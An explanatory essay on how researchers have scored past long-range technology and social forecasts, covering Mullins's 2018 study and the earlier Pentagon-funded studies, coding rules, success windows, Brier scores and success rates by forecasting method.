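# How forecasting method and topic affect the accuracy of technology predictions

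## What verified forecasts are and who has collected them

Technology forecasting means predicting which technologies will exist, what they will be able to do, and when. Governments use these forecasts to plan research, companies use them to choose products and investments, and charitable funders use them to decide which problems to take up early. Some forecasters extrapolate from past measurements, some ask specialists for their judgment, and others build models or write scenarios. Their subjects range from sensors and robots to population and economic growth. Several research teams have checked old predictions to learn whether the method or the subject affects how likely a forecast is to come true.

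*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the best documented of these checks. It covers predictions for ten or more years ahead. The report describes the rules and statistical tests and comes with the underlying data. Two earlier studies for the US Department of Defense led up to it.

### Why lists of hits and misses are not enough

Muehlhauser (2019) pointed out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments about whether anyone can forecast the distant future rest on anecdotes. Writers list a few old predictions that look prescient or a few that failed badly, depending on whether they believe in long-range forecasting. Even if every example is accurate, these lists don't show how often forecasts succeed.

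Examples of successful or failed predictions don't show how accurate a forecaster is unless we also know how many predictions the forecaster made. Suppose two institutes each make 1,000 predictions, and 100 of the first institute's come true but 900 of the second's do. An admirer could fill a chapter with successes from either institute, and a critic could do the same with failures. Only a count that covers all the predictions, including the dull ones that nobody remembers, shows which institute is better.

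Easy predictions are a further problem because a forecaster can build up a good record by sticking to them. A 1976 NASA report forecast that between 1975 and 2000 the American space program would send more data back to Earth than it had in 1974. The forecast came true, but few people would call it foresight. Muehlhauser makes the same point with an invented forecast that world population will exceed five billion in ten years.

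A systematic collection deals with the first problem but only partly with the second. Researchers choose a set of documents, extract the predictions that meet stated conditions, and look up what happened. They also record who made each prediction, how, when, and about what. They can then calculate a success rate from a known number of predictions and compare rates between groups. Easy forecasts still count towards the rate, but other researchers can see them in the collection.

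Muehlhauser would have preferred a series of experiments that tested forecasting methods on many long-range questions. Each experiment would take at least ten years. Checking old forecasts is quicker, but nobody randomly assigned methods or subjects to the forecasters, so a difference in accuracy between two groups may come from something else that differs between them. Outsiders have usually had to do the checking. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, no author or funder of even the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises ever went back to see how the predictions had turned out.

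### The basic terms

Researchers recorded another prediction from the 1976 NASA report *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000* that in 2000 the American space program would be able to provide fully recycling life support systems for large crews in space or on the Moon.

The *forecast length*, also called the time frame or time horizon, is the number of years between when a forecast is made and its predicted date. Here it is 25 years, from 1975 to 2000. Mullins's team had to use some judgment in choosing 1975 as the starting year. NASA began the study in mid-1974 and the report is dated January 1976, but its text places two phases of the work in 1975.

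The *method* is the procedure that produced the forecast. Mullins's team classified this one as qualitative trend analysis because the NASA report describes experts extending trends with the help of existing forecasts, interviews and their own specialized knowledge. That description covers most of the report's forecasts without referring to this one in particular, and the team gave the same label to all 37 forecasts it verified from the report. A method label can therefore be more accurate for a document as a whole than for any single forecast in it.

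A forecast's *domain* is its broad subject. The 2018 study uses six domains: technology, economy, demographics, energy, environment, and natural resources. The life support forecast falls under technology. *Technology areas* divide the technology domain into classes such as sensors, communications, energy and power, air transportation, and autonomous and robotic systems.

A *verified forecast* is a past prediction for which researchers have established whether the event happened and, if so, when. "Verified" in this literature means checked rather than confirmed, so a forecast that proved wrong still counts as verified. The life support forecast is one such case. The team found a 2003 source that described fully closed systems as "beyond today's technology", and evidence from 2017 that the systems then in use still fell short. They searched again in June 2018 and found no change.

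An *unverified forecast* is one that is not yet due, or that researchers could not check. Vague wording and missing records are common obstacles. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would count. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed one million inhabitants in 2000 is fairly precise, but the two sources that Mullins's team found gave figures for other years and not for 2000, so judging the forecast required some guesswork. Researchers can sometimes still judge such forecasts, using methods that are part of the scoring rules.

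The success rate covers only the forecasts that someone managed to check, so unverified forecasts are excluded rather than counted as failures.

### Three linked studies

This line of work began because the American military wanted to avoid surprise. Around the end of the 2000s, the Pentagon's director of defense research and engineering and a warning office of the Defense Intelligence Agency paid for a National Research Council committee to analyze disruptive technologies and help develop ways to forecast them. The committee wrote in its preface that the purpose of predicting technology is to minimize or eliminate surprise.

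The first of the three studies, from 2011, addressed the narrower question of which features of a technology forecast go together with accuracy. The Tauri Group, a consulting firm, carried it out for the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results; Mullins was one of its four authors. The researchers examined the forecasting method and eight other attributes, including the forecast length, the technology area, the maturity and complexity of the technology, and the type of publication in which the forecast appeared. They also assessed how much interpretation it took to extract something measurable from each forecast. The sample contained about 300 forecasts. Mullins gives the number as 300, and New Space Economy, a website about the space industry,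 gives 310 verified forecasts.

The same Pentagon office then paid for a larger version, the 2012 study, which Mullins wrote up that August. According to New Space Economy, the office wanted better forecasting tools and a baseline of past performance to compare new ones with. The larger sample would also show whether the 2011 findings held up.

New Space Economy reports that the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents published by universities, industry, government and other public sources. They judged 2,092 of these assessable, meaning specific, timely, complete and relevant enough to evaluate, and verified 1,055 using 2,016 further documents. These counts are second-hand, so they are worth checking against the original report, which the Defense Technical Information Center holds as ADA568107, before anyone builds on them.

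Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving, sponsored the 2018 study. The organization uses forecasts to look for long-term problems that attract little money, and it wanted to know which forecasting documents deserve the most weight. Muehlhauser, who led the inquiry there, found only a few existing evaluations of long-range forecasts, all with serious limitations. He considered checking old forecasts himself but decided that the effort would probably exceed the value of the result. He then commissioned a follow-up from the team behind the defense studies, whose methods he considered particularly transparent. Their firm was by then operating as Bryce Space and Technology.

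The commission called for at least 400 checked forecasts. The defense studies had covered only technology, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether their findings also held for long-range forecasts on other subjects. The team publicly registered its plan in advance but later departed slightly from its list of documents.

Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents that it judged analytically rigorous and relevant to its mission. They range from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to a 2000 report by the US National Intelligence Council, and include *The Limits to Growth*, the first assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and several United Nations projections. The team dropped one document, the 1987 Brundtland report on environment and development, because all the forecasts in it were other people's.

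Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from the remaining 16 documents. It excluded eight that stated a causal claim or used wording such as "perhaps", and verified 435 (57%) of the 761 assessable forecasts that remained. The report lists 325 unverified forecasts, although subtraction gives 326. The team attributed these to lack of time as well as lack of information, so a better-funded team might have verified more. For the statistical tests, the team also removed 12 verified forecasts with extreme timing errors, leaving 423.

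| Study | Sponsor | Subject | Documents | Extracted | Assessable | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 (Fye and colleagues) | US Department of Defense | Technology | – | – | – | about 300 |
| 2012 (counts from New Space Economy) | US Department of Defense | Technology | 300 | 2,279 | 2,092 | 1,055 |
| 2018 (Mullins) | Open Philanthropy | Six domains, ten years or more ahead | 16 | 769 | 761 | 435 |

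Only 128 of the 435 verified forecasts in the 2018 study concern technology. The rest cover demographics (135), the economy (91), energy (32), natural resources (25) and the environment (24). The 2012 study therefore has about eight times as many technology forecasts, but the 2018 study has open data and covers a wider range of subjects.

The 2018 sample also relies heavily on two documents, which supply nearly a third of its 435 verified forecasts. *Facing the Future*, a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, accounts for 76, and the 1964 RAND study for 61. Forecasts from one document share authors, assumptions and often a method, so the sample provides less information than 435 independent forecasts would.

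The three studies are also not independent of one another. Mullins worked on all of them, the later teams reused the earlier teams' statistical tests, and the NASA report with the life support forecast appears in both the 2012 and the 2018 collections. Agreement among them is still evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

All three exclude forecasts too vague to check. Their findings therefore apply to explicit, dated predictions and may not apply to the vaguer statements about the future often found in speeches and strategy papers.

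### Other collections and other kinds of evidence

Researchers were checking old predictions in bulk before the Pentagon took an interest in doing so. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what later happened, and asked whether experts had done better than other people. In defense research, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report*, examined the predictions in one Army report. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, quantified the accuracy of a group of forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, covering unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare.

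Some researchers have asked a panel to judge whether forecasts came true. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), technologists and futurists rated 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. Mullins's team drew on the same book but looked for documentary evidence of each event and its date. Using a panel is quicker, but the ratings depend more on what its members remember and how generously they read the original wording.

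National Delphi surveys are another source of verified forecasts. RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes it as a series of questionnaires to a group of experts, with controlled feedback of opinions between rounds. In a national survey, a country's experts estimate when particular developments will occur, and follow-up studies count how many have occurred.

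Forecasting tournaments differ from all of these because the organizers write the questions in advance and plan from the start to score the answers. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, sponsored a science and technology tournament under its Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST) program, which collected public forecasts on hundreds of events. Because many people answer the same questions, organizers can compare forecasters without worrying that some picked easier subjects.

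Tournaments have mostly run over short periods, however. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Tetlock's earlier study of expert political judgment included 10-year and 25-year questions, but when he published his book on it in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. More evidence on the long-range questions appeared in 2023.

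## How a prediction is extracted, checked and scored

In 1964 the RAND Corporation published a set of expert predictions, including one that automatic translating machines would enhance worldwide communication in 1984. More than fifty years later, Mullins's team had to decide whether this had come true and, if so, when. Their answer and the success rates that the 2018 study reports for each method and subject depended on a series of coding decisions.

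### From a sentence to a database record

The team accepted a forecast only if it gave a clear time frame of ten years or more, its date was far enough in the past, its method was identifiable, and its wording was specific enough to analyze. The translation forecast meets all four conditions. It gives a year, the RAND report identifies the method as a Delphi survey of experts, and a researcher can check whether translating machines exist.

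To count as "far enough in the past", a forecast had to be past due by at least 30% of the forecast length. The team's rules required this wait because an event can come somewhat late and still count as a success. For a 15-year forecast made in 2000, the wait would have ended in mid-2019, after the study was finished. According to the team's notes, the rule should have excluded all of *Global Trends 2015*, the National Intelligence Council's report from 2000, but one forecast from it is still among the 435, counted as a failure.

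When a sentence contained several predictions, the team entered each one in the database separately. For example, the RAND experts thought that ground forces in 1984 would have a large range of weapons, including non-lethal biological devices, lightweight rocket weapons for individual soldiers, small tactical nuclear bombs and directed-energy weapons. The team recorded these as four predictions and scored all four as failures. Splitting makes each claim easier to check, but it gives a sentence with several predictions more weight than a sentence with one. The RAND sentence accounts for four of the 51 failures among the study's 61 expert-sourcing forecasts.

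For vague words, the team used a standard lexicon that it had developed for the 2012 study and revised for this one. Some of its entries are:

| Wording in the forecast | How the team read it |
|---|---|
| "soon", "shortly", "near future" | 1 to 5 years |
| "not too distant future" | 6 to 10 years |
| "long term" | 11 to 25 years |
| "several" | 4 to 10 |
| "significant" | more than 15% |
| "substantial" | more than 30% |
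| "will", "should", "likely", "probably" | the event will happen |
| "may", "could", "perhaps" | not a forecast, so excluded |
| "in the future" | too vague, so excluded |

Giving each vague word a fixed reading keeps analysts consistent, but it doesn't show what the forecaster meant. A writer who expected "significant" growth in 1967 may have had 5% or 50% in mind.

The team treated "by the year 2000" as a forecast for 2000 itself, although in ordinary English the phrase sets a deadline, which an event in 1980 would meet. Under the study's rules, an event that comes much too early counts as a failure, just like one that comes much too late.

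If a forecast gave a range of years, the team measured its error from the midpoint. If it predicted growth in every year of a period, the team judged it by the last year of that period. If it predicted no change, the team checked only the forecast year.

### Finding out what happened

Analysts then looked for evidence in sources such as government and international publications, conference papers, newspapers and industry websites. They aimed for at least two independent sources and consulted experts if the sources conflicted or they found none. If two sources gave slightly different years, the analysts used the average.

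For the translation forecast, the analysts consulted four sources. Machines that translated particular languages were already running in 1984 but were of limited use. The analysts settled on 2009, when Google Translate could handle more than 40 languages, because they thought its previous level of about 20 was too low to enhance communication worldwide. A threshold of 20 languages would have given an earlier year.

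About 15% of the verified forecasts were checked against only one source. Mullins calls these "soft verifications". Most of them concern demographics. They were necessary where a second source would add little. In food and agriculture, for example, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization collects the figures and other publications copy them.

A senior analyst reviewed each record to see whether the team had classified the forecast properly and whether the evidence was clear, credible and reproducible. If more research was needed, a different person usually did it. Mullins does not report how often two analysts working separately would reach the same verdict. Anyone who wanted to use a language model for the grading would need that figure for comparison.

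The analysts rated how much interpretation each verdict required, on a scale from 5 (none) to 1 (all interpretation). They gave 22% of the verified forecasts a 5, 37% a 4 ("little"), 37% a 3 ("moderate"), 4% a 2 ("a lot") and none a 1.

These ratings are useful, but they don't capture every doubtful reading. In 1975, NASA predicted that by 2000 a given set of space-mission objectives would require substantially less transmitted data than in 1974. The analysts compared the data from Skylab, a 1970s space station, with the far larger daily output of Terra, a satellite launched in 1999. They scored the forecast as a failure and rated it as needing little interpretation. But Skylab and Terra had different objectives, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same objectives came to need less data.

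### The success window and the size of the error

A forecast succeeds if the event happens close enough to the predicted date. Let *M* be the year in which someone made the forecast, *P* the predicted year and *A* the year in which the event actually happened. For a forecast with a single date, the rule is:

|*A* − *P*| ≤ 0.3 × (*P* − *M*)

A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a length of ten years and succeeds if the event happens within three years of 2000, from 1997 to 2003. The translation forecast has a length of 20 years, so its window extends six years on either side of 1984, from 1978 to 1990. It fails because the actual year was 2009. If a forecast gives its own range of years, the team uses that range as the window.

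Longer forecasts have wider windows. The RAND experts predicted that laboratories would create primitive artificial life in 2000, 36 years ahead. The team dated the event to 2010, when the J. Craig Venter Institute created a self-replicating synthetic cell. The prediction still counted as a success because its window extended almost 11 years past 2000. A ten-year forecast with the same error would have failed. Longer forecasts arguably deserve more room, but the 30% figure is a choice. Mullins acknowledges this and tests other widths. A wide window is also easier to hit by luck, so the study compares its results with a random-guess rate.

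Any sharp limit on the error allowed in a successful forecast produces close calls. In 1979, *Facing the Future* predicted that Japan would generate 5 to 10% of world GDP in 2000 and China 7 to 9%. Both forecasts were wrong for 2000. Japan's share fell into its predicted range in 2006, and China's rose into its range in 2007. Because the forecasts looked 21 years ahead, they could be off by up to 6.3 years and still count as successes. The Japan forecast was six years off and counts as a success, while the China forecast was seven years off and counts as a failure.

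These two cases also show that the study converts forecasts of quantities into forecasts of dates. The team checks when the quantity reached the predicted value, rather than how far off the value was in the predicted year. This is more lenient towards quantities that change quickly. Over six years, a quantity growing by 1% a year increases by about 6%, while one growing by 7% a year increases by about 50%. A 20-year forecast can therefore be much further off in size and still succeed if its subject is growing fast, which matters when comparing subjects.

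*Realization* is a separate measure of whether the event happened at any time. Translating machines of the required kind arrived, so that forecast was realized even though it was unsuccessful. RAND's forecast that men would have landed on Mars in 2000 is neither realized nor successful.

The analysts also rated how fully each forecast was realized in the forecast year, and this rating can contradict the success score. *Facing the Future* put Canada's share of world GDP in 2000 at 2%. The share dipped just below 2% in 1995 and was above it again by 2000. The analysts counted the forecast as a success because of the dip, but rated it "not realized at all" for 2000. RAND forecast a world population of about 5.1 billion in 2000. The analysts rated this forecast "fully realized" because the population had passed six billion, but scored it as a failure because the population had reached 5.1 billion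 in 1988, about a year before the window opened.

The *signed error* is the actual year minus the predicted year. If someone predicts a technology for 1990 and it appears in 1987, the signed error is −3 years. For the translation forecast it is +25 years. The *absolute error* ignores the sign, so these become 3 and 25. The average signed error measures whether forecasts were systematically early or late, and the average absolute error measures how far off they typically were. Three forecasts with errors of −6, 0 and +6 years have an average signed error of zero and an average absolute error of four years.

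Neither error can be calculated for an event that has not happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical tests, 236 were realized and have error values, and the other 187 do not. A low average error can therefore be misleading. If nine out of ten of a forecaster's predictions never come true and the tenth is a year late, the average error is one year.

### How the rules treat probabilities

When a forecaster gives a probability, 60% or more counts as a prediction that the event will happen, and 40% or less counts as a prediction that it will not. Anything in between does not count as a forecast and is excluded.

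This throws away information that a *Brier score* would keep. The score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Suppose that three people forecast the same event:

| Stated probability | Study's verdict if it happens | Brier score if it happens | Study's verdict if it doesn't | Brier score if it doesn't |
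|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Success | 0.0025 | Failure | 0.9025 |
| 60% | Success | 0.16 | Failure | 0.36 |
| 55% | Excluded | 0.2025 | Excluded | 0.3025 |

The study's rules count the first two people as equally right if the event happens and equally wrong if it doesn't. The Brier score rewards the first person's confidence if the event happens and penalizes it heavily if it doesn't. The study excludes the third person, whose forecast barely differs from the second's. It would also exclude a forecast that gave a 50% chance of some level of AI by a certain date.

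If two people each predict ten events and six of the ten happen, both have a success rate of 60% under the study's rules, even if one said 60% every time and the other said 95%. The first person's probabilities were exactly right on average, while the second person was badly overconfident. The first person's average Brier score is 0.24 and the second's is about 0.36, where lower is better.

The Brier score also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If they believe an event has probability *q* but report *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. The study's rules, by contrast, give them no reason to distinguish between 60% and 99%.

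The team could not simply have used Brier scores, because Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts often give no indication of confidence, or use words such as "possibly" that mean very different things to different people. He mentioned a proposal for inferring probabilities from such wording but wanted it tested more before relying on it. Brier scores also don't adjust for how hard a question is. Someone who forecasts the weather may score better than someone who forecasts new social movements because the weather is easier to predict.

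### Cases that the rules do not settle

One of RAND's 1964 forecasts was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The dates are clear, but the lexicon has no entry for "wide". Muehlhauser points out that the forecast may have come true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. It could count as a success if thousands are enough, but it fails if billions are required, because billions of people went online only after 1991.

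In 1964, RAND experts forecast lightweight rocket weapons for soldiers. The team coded this forecast as having occurred in 1942, when the American army introduced the bazooka, which gives a signed error of −42 years. The experts presumably knew about the bazooka, so they probably meant something else. Mullins agrees that the analysts may have misread such forecasts, and the team accounted for this by recording a higher degree of interpretation. The forecast still counts as a failure, but it might have been better to set it aside as unclear.

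The analysts handled a similar case differently. RAND also expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases to be available in 2000. Vaccines against individual diseases already existed in 1964, so the analysts assumed that the experts meant a universal vaccine and scored the forecast as unrealized. They noted that the phrase could also mean vaccines for individual diseases, which came decades before the forecast, or one vaccine against several bacteria and viruses, for which they suggested a date of 2002 or earlier. A date of 2002 would have made the forecast a success, because the window ran from 1989 to 2010.

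The score of a numerical forecast can also depend on whether analysts check the predicted change or the predicted level. *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, published in 1980, predicted the area of arable land in several parts of the world, but its figures for 1975 did not match the World Bank figures that analysts used to check it. For Latin America, the analysts looked for the predicted increase of 28.5 million hectares, which they dated to 2002, and counted the forecast as a success. For Japan, they looked for the predicted level of 5.1 million hectares. By the World Bank's figures, Japan had fallen to that level in 1969, eleven years before the report came out, so they counted the forecast as a failure. If they had also checked the level for Latin America, that forecast would not have been a success in 2002, because the region had 144.4 million hectares and the predicted level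 was 165 million.

Definitions also matter when a technology exists but few people use it. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 was realized because developers had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then was not. The study follows the wording in each case, so predicting only that something will exist is easier than predicting that people will use it.

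### Judging forecasts by sales

Predictions can also be scored by whether the technology became important, rather than by whether it exists. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did this with the lists of ten "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* published in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The magazine had said its choices would soon have a profound impact on the economy and on how people live and work. Funk took this to mean that they should have large markets, and looked up their sales, mostly for 2015.

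Four of the 40 technologies had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. Funk excluded seven, including "enviromatics" and "untangling code", because he found no market data and considered the terms too vague. He could instead have counted them as having no market, which would have lowered the magazine's success rate from 12% to 10%.

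Funk also looked for successes that the magazine had missed. He found eight technologies that had come to market after 2003, had passed $10 billion in sales by 2015 and had never appeared on its lists. Smartphones were the largest at $400 billion, followed by cloud computing at $175 billion. The 2018 study has no such check because it starts from what forecasters wrote down. A document can therefore score well even if it omits the most important developments of its period.

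Scoring predictions by sales still requires judgment. To find data, Funk searched for "big data" instead of data mining and "smart grid" instead of power grid control, and these broader terms account for two of his four successes. He picked the missed technologies from the business press, already knowing which ones had succeeded. The score also depends on when the predictions are checked. Natural language processing, now the basis of AI chatbots, was on the 2001 list but had a market of only $1 billion to $5 billion when he checked.

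Funk compares the magazine unfavorably with Kahn and Wiener, whose 1967 predictions had a success rate of over 40% when a panel assessed them. The comparison is weak because the panel did not apply the $10 billion sales threshold. The 2018 study could not have used the magazine's lists because they gave no dates, and "soon" means one to five years in the study's lexicon, which is too short for long-range forecasts.

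### Forecasts that drop out

Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts but used only 423 in the statistical tests, mostly because 326 were never verified. The team had already left out many other predictions during extraction. It skipped most of the predictions in NASA's 1976 space forecast, for example, because they were vague, used words such as "may" or "could", or appeared in charts of what was possible. As a result, cautious forecasters are underrepresented in the sample.

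The team counted 152 successes among the 435 verified forecasts, or 35%. Another 326 assessable forecasts were unverified. If all of them had failed, the success rate across all 761 forecasts would be 20%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 35% rate applies to the full set only if the unverified forecasts succeeded about as often as the verified ones.

The forecasts that could be verified may not represent those that couldn't. Forecasts about population or GDP are relatively easy to check because official bodies publish the figures every year, while the use of a new farming technique may leave few records. It can also be easier to document that something happened than that it didn't, which would raise the success rate. The share of forecasts verified also varied between documents. The team's source list shows 38 usable forecasts for *Agriculture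 2000*, a 1983 report by the Battelle Memorial Institute, but the team verified only seven, all of which succeeded. For Kahn and Wiener's book, the list shows 33 usable forecasts. The team verified 32 of them, and 12 succeeded. These lists don't match the final counts for every document, but the difference in the share verified is large enough to make Battelle's perfect score unconvincing.

The 12 forecasts that the team removed for extreme timing errors were all failures, so removing them raises the success rate from 35% to 36%. Five of them were for technologies, including the bazooka, that supposedly appeared before anyone made the forecast, which suggests that the cutoff removed some coding problems. It missed at least one, because it removed only errors of more than 23 years. RAND's forecast of small tactical nuclear bombs, which the American army had deployed in 1961, has an error of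 exactly −23 years and so stayed in. Without it, the average absolute error of the expert-sourcing forecasts would fall from 10.05 years to about 9.3, by a recalculation from Mullins's figures.

The translation forecast, which came true 25 years late, was also among the 12. The statistical tests omit it but count the forecast of a Mars landing, which has never happened, as a failure.

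## Forecasting methods and their measured accuracy

The forecasts of translating machines and a Mars landing both came from specialists RAND questioned for its 1964 study. Other forecasters in the 2018 collection extended measured trends, built models or wrote scenarios. Mullins's team classified every forecast under one of seven methods and compared how often each method's forecasts came true. Among the five methods with enough forecasts to compare, expert sourcing was the least accurate by a wide margin. Quantitative trend analysis was the most accurate, but its small lead over models could be due to chance.

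### The seven method labels

Mullins names the methods without defining them, so the best guide to each label is the set of documents that carry it.

In *quantitative trend analysis*, the forecaster fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it to predict the value in a future year, or the year in which the quantity will reach a given value. The method assumes that whatever drove the trend in the past will continue to do so. The National Academies cite Moore's law as an example, since it treats the past rate of improvement in computer processing as a guide to future performance. Half of the 80 verified forecasts under this label come from the United Nations' 1969 report *Growth of the World's Urban and Rural Population, 1920–2000*.

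Forecasters can extend the same measurements of a technology's progress by plotting them against calendar time or against the total amount manufacturers have produced. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012) compared these approaches by *hindcasting*, making forecasts from the data available at a past date and checking them against what followed. Forecasts based on production were more accurate than those based on time, including for randomly chosen subsets of the technologies. A single success rate for quantitative trend analysis therefore averages across methods that differ in accuracy.

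*Qualitative trend analysis* covers only the 37 verified forecasts from NASA's 1976 report, in which experts extended trends by judgment instead of fitting a curve.

*Models* are sets of equations that describe how several quantities affect one another. The forecaster supplies the equations, starting values and assumptions, and the model calculates how each quantity changes over time. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer simulation to link population, industry, food, resources and pollution. The National Academies' committee thought a model's specific forecast matters less than the trends it reveals and how the results change under different assumptions. Scoring one run as a prediction can miss what the modelers wanted to learn.

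*Gaming and scenarios* covers stories about alternative futures and exercises in which people act out a situation. Both start from assumptions about the forces at work and describe one or more possible worlds. Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* is an example. Kahn often began with a "surprise-free" scenario, though he recognized that a future without surprises was unlikely. If analysts take predictions from several incompatible scenarios, some of those predictions have to fail.

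*Expert sourcing* turns the judgment of specialists into a date or a probability. RAND's 1964 Delphi survey supplies 60 of the 61 verified forecasts in this category. Participants in a Delphi survey give reasons for their answers, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary and can revise their answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle, and the group's forecast is usually the median. Half of RAND's respondents had no connection with RAND, and six were European. According to the National Academies, RAND asked participants to list scientific breakthroughs they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years.

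*Source analysis* appears to mean drawing predictions from existing publications. All eight forecasts under this label come from the first assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research. Mullins's team applied the label *multiple methods* to only one document, Battelle's *Agriculture 2000*, which briefly describes its methods as personal interviews and literature.

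### Other ways of grouping methods

The National Academies' committee sorted forecasting methods into four groups, most of which correspond to labels in the 2018 study.

| National Academies group | Examples | Nearest labels in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Judgmental or intuitive | One expert's forecast, group forecasts, Delphi surveys | Expert sourcing |
| Extrapolation and trend analysis | Extended trends, growth curves, analogies with past cases | Quantitative and qualitative trend analysis |
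| Models | Economic models, neural networks, influence diagrams | Models |
| Scenarios and simulations | Scenarios, working backward from an imagined future, war games | Gaming and scenarios |

The committee discussed prediction markets separately as a newer technique. Participants trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. This estimate combines many people's judgments, although the method looks quantitative because it produces a number that changes in real time.

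Several methods in the other groups also rely on judgment. In forecasting by analogy, for example, an administrator asks at least five experts to name past situations that resemble the present one and rate how similar they are. The administrator then applies a rule chosen in advance, such as predicting the same outcome as in the most similar case. The committee grouped this method with trend analysis because it uses historical data.

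An influence diagram maps the decisions and uncertain events that lead to an outcome, with probabilities attached. The committee suggested polling experts for the probabilities and values. If forecasters do this, the model's inputs come from an expert survey, so its output can be no better than the experts' answers.

Mullins's team faced the same difficulty with whole documents. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* covers subjects such as energy, forestry and water, and the team noted that each had its own methodology. The team still labeled all 49 verified forecasts from the report "models". These make up 45% of the forecasts with that label.

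How methods are grouped can change their measured accuracy. In the 2018 study, the two kinds of trend analysis together succeeded 53 times out of 117, or 45%. But the "qualitative" trends in the NASA report were largely expert judgments. Grouping them with expert sourcing instead would give the judgmental methods 25 successes out of 98, or 26%, compared with 16% for expert sourcing alone. The judgmental methods would still be less accurate than measured trends, but by a smaller margin.

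Other groupings are based on the forecaster's beliefs or purpose. TFI, a firm founded by the forecaster John Vanston, distinguishes extrapolators, pattern analysts, goal analysts, counter-punchers and intuitors. Extrapolators believe large forces drive the future in a continuous and fairly predictable way, while intuitors think the future is too complex for statistical techniques and rely on judgment. Vanston advised looking at a problem from at least two of the five viewpoints.

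In *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, the foreign-policy think tank fp21 uses three categories: human judgment forecasting, quantitative prediction and foresight. People who practice foresight work through possible futures to improve planning in the present. Many scenarios belong in this category. A low success rate is a reason not to read them as predictions, but they can help planners even if they never come true.

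### What the defense studies found

In their 2011 study, Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative methods. Of the nine attributes they examined, only method and forecast length had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. But expert sourcing produced the most forecasts of events that had happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

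In the larger 2012 study, forecasts from quantitative trend analysis also had statistically higher success rates than forecasts from other methods, according to New Space Economy. Six of the eight methods did significantly better than random guessing. Mullins likewise describes quantitative trend analysis as statistically better than all other methods in the team's earlier research.

These results agree with older studies that Mullins cites, in which quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones at forecasting markets and company earnings, among other things. In the same literature, J. Scott Armstrong found that experts who reached a judgment together were markedly less accurate than averages of experts' separate answers. Robert Carbone and colleagues found that accuracy fell when experts reviewed and adjusted quantitative forecasts.

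Given Armstrong's finding, the RAND survey should have had an advantage, because its participants answered questionnaires rather than meeting face to face. The Delphi method it used was also designed to limit the influence of dominant individuals and the pressure to conform. Face-to-face discussion is therefore unlikely to explain the survey's poor record in the 2018 study.

### Success rates in the 2018 study

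The table shows the success rates for the 435 verified forecasts. The last column, calculated from Mullins's counts, gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with each result.

| Method | Verified | Successes | Success rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple methods | 7 | 7 | 100% | 65–100% |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% | 37–58% |
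| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 | 41% | 26–57% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% | 29–47% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% | 23–38% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 10 | 16% | 9–28% |
| Source analysis | 8 | 1 | 13% | 2–47% |

The first and last rows contain too few forecasts to support firm conclusions. Battelle's perfect score is also odd, because its method combined interviews and literature, which are the sources used in expert sourcing and source analysis, the two labels with the lowest success rates. It is more likely that the seven forecasts the team managed to check were easy than that combining these sources improved accuracy so much.

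Some analysts recommend combining data with judgment. New Space Economy reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, cited the Tauri Group's work in a 2024 publication and concluded that such combinations are generally more successful. That may be true, but the seven Battelle forecasts are poor evidence for it.

Among the five larger groups, the intervals for quantitative trends, qualitative trends and models overlap heavily. Only the interval for expert sourcing is clearly separate from the one for quantitative trends. The intervals are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if forecasts from the same document were independent.

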